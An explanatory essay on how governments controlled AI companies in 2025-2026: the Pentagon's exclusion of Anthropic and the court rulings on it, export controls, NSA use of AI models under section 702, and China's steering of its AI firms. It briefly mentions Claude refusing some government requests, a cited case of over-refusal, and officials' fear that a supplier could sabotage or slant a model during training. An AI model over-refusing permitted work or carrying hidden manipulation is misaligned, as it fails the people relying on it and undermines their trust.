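In 2025 the Trump administration mostly loosened government control of AI companies. It revoked Biden's reporting order, abandoned the rule on model weights, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The government was also becoming a large customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Within eight months it had barred the company from doing business with it, in a dispute over two prohibited uses of Anthropic's models.

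### The contract and its two limits

Neither side contested most of the facts of the dispute set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the department had Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, on looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked the model to do. The department evidently didn't find the limits alarming, since it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while they were in force.

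In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft terms all winter. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

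At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military six months to replace it and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal designation the same day.

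### What each side feared

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law should limit what the armed forces do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. It also feared that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the department was doing. A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the court this in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. To support this, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. An army that has to call a supplier during an emergency, such as the drone attack Michael liked to use as an example, has a real problem.

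Michael gave a further reason on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he complained about the company's limits on weapons development and battlefield management. Freedom Bunker reports that he asked who was in his department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". If a missile maker can't use Claude for its work, Michael has a reason to keep Claude out of that work even if he trusts Anthropic. But the limits he described are wider than the two in the court record, and he may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

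Anthropic argued that it knew its model's weaknesses better than the customer did. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. He saw a gap in surveillance law and also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. In early March Anthropic said that operational decisions belonged to the military, and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Before the designation he had also confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

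On sabotage, Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the company could not stop, change or switch off a model the military had installed, and that the Pentagon could examine each model before using it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). This is a good answer for installed copies, and the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter them. It is less convincing for the next version, which the department will want and which Anthropic could sabotage during training. But every AI company trains its own models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and it could have dealt with that by buying from another company.

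### Two laws, two courts

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue twice. It sued in San Francisco over the designation under section 3252, a 2010 law, and over Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. It sued in Washington over the designation under the 2018 law on federal supply chains.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans |
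| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything and made the block permanent |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In April the appeals judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department of War obtains AI in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They thought it too risky to interfere while the United States was fighting Iran, though they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

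Anthropic won four of its five claims in San Francisco, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She found that section 3252 covers sabotage by an adversary and gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the president's and Hegseth's posts. Lin thought the officials' behaviour didn't fit their stated fear, because they had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, kept negotiating with it after the designation, and later discussed working with it on its new Mythos model.

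Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes. Replying for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious argument for dropping the supplier, but it does little to justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with thousands of other companies.

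The Washington judges applied a broader statute. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a model's design by training the model to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she had applied a different law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

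The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The known case in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model.

Rozenshtein's analysis of the Defense Production Act gave companies a reason to build their limits into the model. But under the September ruling, such a limit can be grounds for excluding the company. Most AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary could make a similar case against almost any of them. Anthropic made much the same point on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued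 that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The technology trade association CCIA also objected, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain what counts as a risk.

On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. In the meantime, the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it could not make those contractors drop Anthropic altogether, and civilian agencies could still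 buy from the company.

The military could not immediately stop using Claude. It used the model in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos, although the agency is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a risk. The department's order of 5 March allowed 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still under way.

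Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed the figure (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The company still went on to hold the largest share sale in history. Thompson had argued that a government would destroy a company that tried to dictate terms to its army, but the US government did considerably less to Anthropic.

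### The terms OpenAI got

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's collapsed. According to the principles OpenAI published in July 2026, its defence contracts do not permit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On paper, the first two limits are the same as Anthropic's, and OpenAI added the third.

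There are at least two possible explanations for why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits. They may be weaker in practice than Anthropic's, for instance if they forbid only what the law or the department's own policy already forbids. Amodei suspected something like this and called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. He later apologised for the message, which he had written within hours of Trump's ban. Alternatively, the two companies' limits may be much the same, and the Pentagon may have objected mainly to Anthropic's public criticism and its apparent wish to be consulted. Judge Lin's findings support the second explanation. The exact wording of the contracts would settle the matter, because a ban is much weaker if the customer, rather than the supplier, interprets it.

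### June 2026

The government next turned to what AI companies release to the public. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models before release. According to Broadband Breakfast, the NSA, an agency inside the Department of War, runs the testing. OpenAI has suggested that federal testing might belong with the Commerce Department's civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A separate directive on defence and intelligence followed on 5 June.

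The same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed. The controls lasted until the end of June.

The government's complaints in the two clashes were nearly opposite. In February the Department of War thought Anthropic's limits on its model were too strict, and in June the Commerce Department thought they were too easy to get around. A government can consistently want a model that obeys the army and refuses criminals, but different officials were pursuing these two aims with whatever law was available. They imposed a compulsory restriction within weeks of a new order that promised voluntary review.

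### Shares and promises

Trump promised in June to look into public stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly offered 5%, but no transfer of shares had been announced by early December. A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits and, at most, a weak voice in how the company is run.

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, who has called for "self-policing" in the industry. The accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves regulation possible, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Amodei signed four days after Anthropic lost to the administration in court in Washington, while the company was deciding whether to seek a rehearing. Both sides evidently treated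 the lawsuit as a separate matter.

In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The new title gives Clayton no legal power over AI companies, so he would have to persuade agencies that have such power to use it.

### The president and Nvidia's board

Trump intervened at Nvidia to help its chief executive, Jensen Huang, unlike in his dealings with Anthropic. As Lau and colleagues recount, Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of his resignation, and Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the board to reinstate him.

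A company's board normally chooses the chief executive on behalf of the owners. Trump influenced the choice by pressure alone, much as the naval officers persuaded General Electric not to go through with a sale in 1919. His motive is uncertain. The Associated Press says he believes the AI industry drives the stock market, so a trillion-dollar loss might have been enough to make him intervene. National security seems a less likely motive, since the suspicions about the affair would have been a reason to leave Huang out.

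Other officials were tightening the rules on Nvidia's business at the same time. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its new rule on renting chips through overseas data centres. On 23 November, by which time Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Huang appeared before Congress in early December, once in private and once in public, and did little to reassure his questioners.

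### What the November elections changed

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies, federal surveillance and the White House's part in the Nvidia affair, which requires a majority in only one house. Courts can treat congressional silence as consent, so hearings may matter legally even if no bill passes.

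Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Some Republicans support tighter rules, particularly on chip exports, and leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

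The proposals under discussion would mostly give power to civilian regulators. They include federal safety standards, compulsory incident reports, independent evaluation of the most capable models, and a requirement that some companies be able to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so support for some of these proposals may win votes. Democrats had not agreed on a plan by early December, and state governments may act first. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November.

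### A trend or a series of improvisations?

The ladder from reporting to ownership fits some of these events better than others.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Nearest rung | Who acted | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic | Priority contracts | Department of War | No, it issued no order |
| 27 February to 4 March | Exclusion of Anthropic | None, because the government was refusing to buy | The president and the Department of War | Yes, though a court struck down much of it |
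| 2 June | Review before release | Testing | The president, with the NSA as tester | No |
| June | Restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Veto over release | Commerce Department | Yes, until the end of the month |
| From June | Talk of public stakes in AI companies | Shareholding | The White House | No |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Reporting and testing | The president | No |
| November | Return of Nvidia's chief executive | A power of ownership, used without shares | The president and vice president | No, but the board gave way |

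The administration was mostly responding to particular events, often with a tool that Congress had designed for something else. Its measures did not become broader and more binding over time, as they should have if it had been carrying out a plan to take control of AI companies. Its strongest use of power over a release came in June and lasted less than a month, and the accord in September had no legal force. Officials also worked against each other. They negotiated with a company while declaring it a threat, used its newest model while removing its older ones, and blacklisted Megaspeed while the president was trying to save the job of Nvidia's chief executive.

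Improvised measures can still give the government lasting powers. The Commerce Department has shown it can in effect take a model off the American market with an export rule, and it has kept the option of doing so again. Unless the full court reverses the September ruling, any later administration can use that ruling to exclude a supplier whose model refuses too many requests. Both powers are reasons to expect state control to grow even if nobody planned it, and they support the Cairo Review's description of soft nationalisation better than the accord or the share talks do.

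The evidence for military control in particular is weaker. The Department of War began the dispute with Anthropic and won the right to stop buying from it, but gained no say over what Anthropic builds or sells to others. The Commerce Department did use that kind of power, and the president took part in more of these events than any agency. Much of what he did depended on his own relationships with a few executives, so a successor might not be able to do the same. A law that made testing compulsory for every developer would be a clearer sign of a trend than anything in the table, because it would not depend on one official's opinion of one company.

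## How do intelligence agencies watch AI companies and work through them?

The bans, orders and lawsuits of 2026 were mostly public, but intelligence agencies deal with companies more quietly. They can watch a company by monitoring its staff, security, training runs and unreleased models. They can also work through it by obtaining its customers' data or by using its models to analyse information from elsewhere.

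Watching AI companies and working through them both cost a government far less than owning them. PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collects data from large internet companies, cost $20 million a year, according to a slide leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government doesn't have to compensate shareholders. It can also keep the arrangement secret, which matters because foreign targets stop using a service once they distrust it.

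Watching a company does not amount to state control, but officials need information before they can use their powers. The Cairo Review notes public reports that officials learned about the way around Fable 5's safeguards from Amazon's cloud business, one of Anthropic's suppliers.

### Telegrams, cipher machines and email

| Programme | Years | Scale | How it became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
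| Project SHAMROCK | 1945–1975 | NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the early 1970s | A Senate inquiry in 1975 | The NSA had already closed it; Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978 |
| Crypto AG | Under secret agency ownership, 1970–2018 | More than 120 countries bought its machines | Journalists obtained the CIA's internal history in 2020 | A Swiss parliamentary inquiry |
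| PRISM | Since 2007 | The NSA collected over 250 million internet communications a year by 2011, about nine-tenths of them through PRISM | Snowden's leak in 2013 | Congress renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024 |

SHAMROCK began at the end of the Second World War, when army officers asked the companies that carried international telegrams to keep handing over copies, as they had under wartime censorship. One was a subsidiary of RCA, the radio company that the Navy had helped to create. The executives feared prosecution, and in 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured them that the government would protect them. No court had approved the arrangement. The NSA later searched the telegrams for names on watch lists that included civil-rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War.

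The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, through a Liechtenstein foundation for $5.75 million. They sold many customers machines whose codes they could break, and made a profit. They chose ownership only because they could hide it, since few governments would have bought a cipher machine from a company that openly belonged to the CIA.

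An AI company with listed shares could not easily hide such an owner. But a foreign ministry that uses an American model has a similar worry, because it can't tell by inspecting the weights whether someone trained the model to give it slanted advice. There is no public evidence that an intelligence agency has tampered with a commercial model in this way.

The NSA's PRISM programme relies on legal orders rather than favours or hidden ownership. An analyst picks a foreigner's email address, the FBI passes it to the company, and the company hands over the account's messages. When the programme became public, the companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers, and in 2014 a government watchdog's description of the procedure supported their denial.

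### What must a company do when it receives an order?

The legal basis for PRISM is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect.
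2. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year.
3. The government then sends directives to companies, which must help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States.

The court does not approve individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 of them in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

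A company can challenge a directive before the court. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt. Yahoo resisted similar orders under an earlier law in 2007 and 2008. The government threatened to seek fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost. The public didn't learn which company had brought the case until 2013.

The law also requires the company to keep orders secret. The company may consult its lawyers, but it may not warn the customer, and it can publish the number of orders it receives only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. In return, the law protects it from lawsuits and makes the government pay for its help at the going rate. A federal provision reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Preemption* bars states from investigating a communications provider's alleged help to intelligence agencies. California can sue OpenAI over its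 testing practices, but it probably could not use the case to find out whether OpenAI helps the NSA.

Section 702 almost certainly covers AI companies that store their customers' conversations. It applies to businesses that offer the public computer storage or processing, and in 2024 Congress extended it to most other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026) testified to Congress that it now covers "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. No directive to an AI company is publicly known. Such a directive could require the company to hand over a foreign target's chats but not the model weights, which are not anyone's communications.

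The law is also of little use for watching the AI company itself. The agencies may not target a "U.S. person", a term that includes American companies, according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. To learn about an American company's training runs, an agency therefore needs the company's consent or another law, such as the Defense Production Act, which includes a power to demand reports.

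Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 when Congress could not agree on a renewal, but collection continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing directives bind companies until they expire, and the legal protection continues too. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. If Congress hasn't renewed the law by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

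Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not greatly reduced collection. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, citing The Intercept, reports that he still wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not refuse to comply. Officials evidently don't want to depend on contempt proceedings to get companies' help.

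### What were the agencies doing with AI companies by late 2026?

The best-documented way that intelligence agencies watch AI companies is through tests of models before release. In the voluntary review under the June executive order, officials use classified tests to measure a model's abilities, so the NSA learns what the model can do before foreign governments or the public can try it. The Cairo Review describes the government as an "early user" as well as an evaluator, so the same access could help an agency plan its own operations. It also cites reports that several AI executives now think the government expects early access, even though the order makes the review voluntary.

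Testing a finished model shows an agency little about how the company trained it or what the company plans to train next. Testing can also reveal things that officials want kept secret. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

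Security clearances, which Anthropic needed for its classified work, let the government investigate an AI company's staff. Employees who do secret work must disclose relatives abroad, foreign contacts, debts and past addresses, and the government keeps checking their records afterwards. Researchers who don't do secret work don't need a clearance, and foreign citizens normally can't get one. Vetting therefore covers only part of the workforce, and it may miss the people who know most about the next model.

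*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more direct method, in which a government agency would regularly interview AI companies' employees. It also proposed a hotline with staff who could recognise an AI emergency. In one of the paper's scenarios, employees see that a new system endangers national security but don't know whom to tell. Interviews would reveal plans that no test of a finished model could. They would work badly if employees thought that an honest answer might get them fired or get the company's model banned.

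The evidence about the NSA's own use of AI is thinner, because most of it comes from unnamed people:

- **Use of Mythos.** In April 2026 Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using an early version of the model. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays the report, which adds that British intelligence services had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.
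- **Engineers at the agency.** In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt the model and advise on its use. Mail.ru's *СМИ*, a Russian summary of that report, attributes this to two unnamed people. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny it, and Anthropic did not comment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.
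- **Attacks on foreign networks.** The same report said that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. One unnamed person said the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran, which describes what it could do, not what the NSA had done with it. It was unclear whether the model or the engineers had taken part in live operations.

The NSA probably used Mythos, since two newspapers reported it from separate sources. The claim about engineers is plausible but comes from only one newspaper. TechSpot says the NSA used the model despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the ban did not apply to the NSA.

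Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans but had not ruled out foreign espionage or cyberattacks, so the reported work need not break its rules. The distinction is harder to apply to data collected under section 702, which includes Americans' messages to foreign targets. If the NSA ran Claude over all of that data, the model would read many Americans' messages, and the company and the agency might disagree about whether this was mass surveillance. Anthropic engineers inside the agency might see some of what officials ask Claude to do, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling their colleagues at the company, who can't see it themselves.

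### The case for closer watching

The strongest security argument is that a foreign state could steal model weights. It would get the results of billions of dollars of research without paying for it, and could remove the safeguards. Wasil and colleagues warn that the US government might be able to do little once the weights had leaked, so they have to be protected before the model becomes dangerous.

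AI companies have already lost secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was building ties with Chinese companies. In 2023 a hacker read discussions among OpenAI's staff on an internal forum. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. Neither case involved model weights, but the government could not help OpenAI because it did not know about the breach.

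An AI company also can't match what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. A 2024 study from RAND, a research organisation that works closely with the US government, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and concluded that companies would need help from the national security agencies to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

This is a good argument for vetting people who can copy the weights, testing the company's defences and warning it about attacks. It does not justify access to customers' conversations, because reading them does not protect the weights. Close cooperation also creates a security risk, since each extra copy of a model is another target and agencies can have their own secrets stolen. In 2017 criminals and foreign states used hacking tools stolen from the NSA to attack hospitals and companies around the world.

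### The case against it

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than they could read. By 2011, the NSA was collecting 250 million communications a year, which would take about 2,000 full-time analysts to read at one minute each. An AI model could read them all for $25,000 a year, if each took 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost 10 cents, the price that Dwarkesh Patel used in his estimate for surveillance cameras. Even at a hundred times that price, the total would be $2.5 million a year, a small expense for an intelligence agency.

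Intelligence agencies had too few people to read all the data available to them, which protected people whom no law protected. AI removes that limit. In November 2026, more than two dozen civil-liberties groups wrote to congressional leaders that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data at scale, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* The groups want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages in section 702 data. They also want Congress to stop the government from buying personal information that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

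Misuse is a reasonable concern. FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches of Section 702 databases between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The people they looked up included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol and donors to a congressional campaign. Searches that take less work would also make it easier to stop protests before they begin, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

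Supporters of section 702 reply that it is among the government's best sources of intelligence. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that officials need no warrant to read what they already lawfully hold, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The comparison is weak in one respect, because someone who emails a foreign target, unlike a taxpayer filing a return, doesn't know that the government has the message.

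### Who checks the agencies?

The surveillance court reviews the rules for section 702 each year, the intelligence committees of Congress can question officials in secret, and inspectors general investigate from inside the government. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, another watchdog, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

The FBI's officially counted searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and the Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% followed the rules in the year to April 2025. But in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to software filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Critics,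 citing press accounts of the ruling, argued that agencies were leaving such searches out of their official counts, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* If so, the 98.6% rate is weak evidence that those searches followed the rules.

The ruling was still secret in late October, although the government was legally required to publish it or a summary by 13 September. Congress was therefore debating whether to renew the law while most of its members and the public had not seen the court's latest findings on how the agencies used it.

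Oversight of the agencies' work with AI models is weaker still. The surveillance court approves the collection and searching of communications, but not the purchase of a model, the placement of engineers or the tests before release. Oversight of these falls mainly to inspectors general and the intelligence committees. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House committee from January 2027, has promised "aggressive" oversight. He also wanted Congress to renew section 702 before then, while his party had less power to insist on a warrant.

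## How do China and other states control their AI companies?

An American company can challenge a surveillance order in court, but a Chinese company has little chance of winning such a challenge because the Communist Party supervises the courts. Chinese officials can therefore often get what they want with a phone call. In an essay on nationalisation for The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo calls China's approach "state steering". He argues that Beijing has so many ways of directing private companies that it has little need to own them, and that a takeover could drive away the engineers who make them valuable.

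### Inside the company

The Chinese Communist Party has branches in most large companies. Its constitution requires one in any workplace with three or more party members, and by its own count 73% of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the party committee takes part in major decisions. In a private company, it usually has no formal power over the business, but it gives officials direct access to the managers.

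Managers tend to give the party committee more attention when they are in trouble. In April 2018 regulators closed a popular joke app that belonged to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for content that clashed with socialist values. He promised to strengthen party work in the company and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

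Golden shares give the Chinese state a more formal kind of influence. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund backed by the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. A 1% holding earns little, so the buyer presumably wanted the board seat. ByteDance's foreign investors kept their shares because they held them in the parent company, not the subsidiary.

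### Products, chips and customers

Since August 2023, companies have had to submit generative AI services to regulators before offering them to the Chinese public. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months that year while officials wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. The procedure has since become more like registration. Companies must still run many tests, but most of the work concerns political and social content.

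This may explain why Beijing has been relaxed about other dangers. In July 2026, the month after Washington restricted Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers reported on 23 July that K3 had broken through an entire simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten. The best American models succeeded six or seven times out of ten, so K3 was less dangerous, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Either Beijing thought the risk acceptable or its tests did not cover it.

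That tolerance may not last. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, an American think tank, writes that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a turn away from open weights. Sheehan expects China's regulators to cope with a model as capable as Mythos more smoothly than Washington did, because they can add cyber tests to their existing procedure.

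The state also provides some of the computing power and funding. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes subsidised computing power, a national network intended to pool the capacity of public and private data centres, and an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups. A start-up that depends on this help has a reason to please the officials who allocate it. The help gives officials less power over Alibaba and ByteDance, which spend tens of billions of dollars of their own money. RAND credits private companies with most of the industry's growth and criticises the state's allocation of chips as inefficient.

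Chinese officials can affect even the largest companies by telling them which chips not to buy. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told big technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. President Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let companies buy the H200, whose sale he had approved, because China wanted to develop its own chips (ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Trump is not a neutral source, but Chinese developers are short of computing power and are unlikely to have turned down better chips by choice.

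Governments use purchasing to reward AI companies. After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in early 2025, local governments began building the company's models into their own systems, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The Cairo Review reports that the agency in charge of the central government's companies has pushed them to invest in computing and support the wider use of AI. DeepSeek gives its weights away, so governments can adopt its models without paying it, but adoption still brings the company official favour.

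### Keeping people in the country

The Chinese government has been making it harder for AI researchers to leave the country. In early 2025 officials advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. DeepSeek's developers reportedly had to hand in their passports, though it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this.

By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September 2026 The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval.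 Both articles come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many employees need approval.

The restrictions could backfire by giving ambitious engineers a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission to leave. The industry would then lose them before anyone knew how valuable they would be.

### Manus tries to leave

Manus came close to being a perfect example of movable wealth. It is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision, and it reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months. Butterfly Effect, the Chinese start-up that built it, had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

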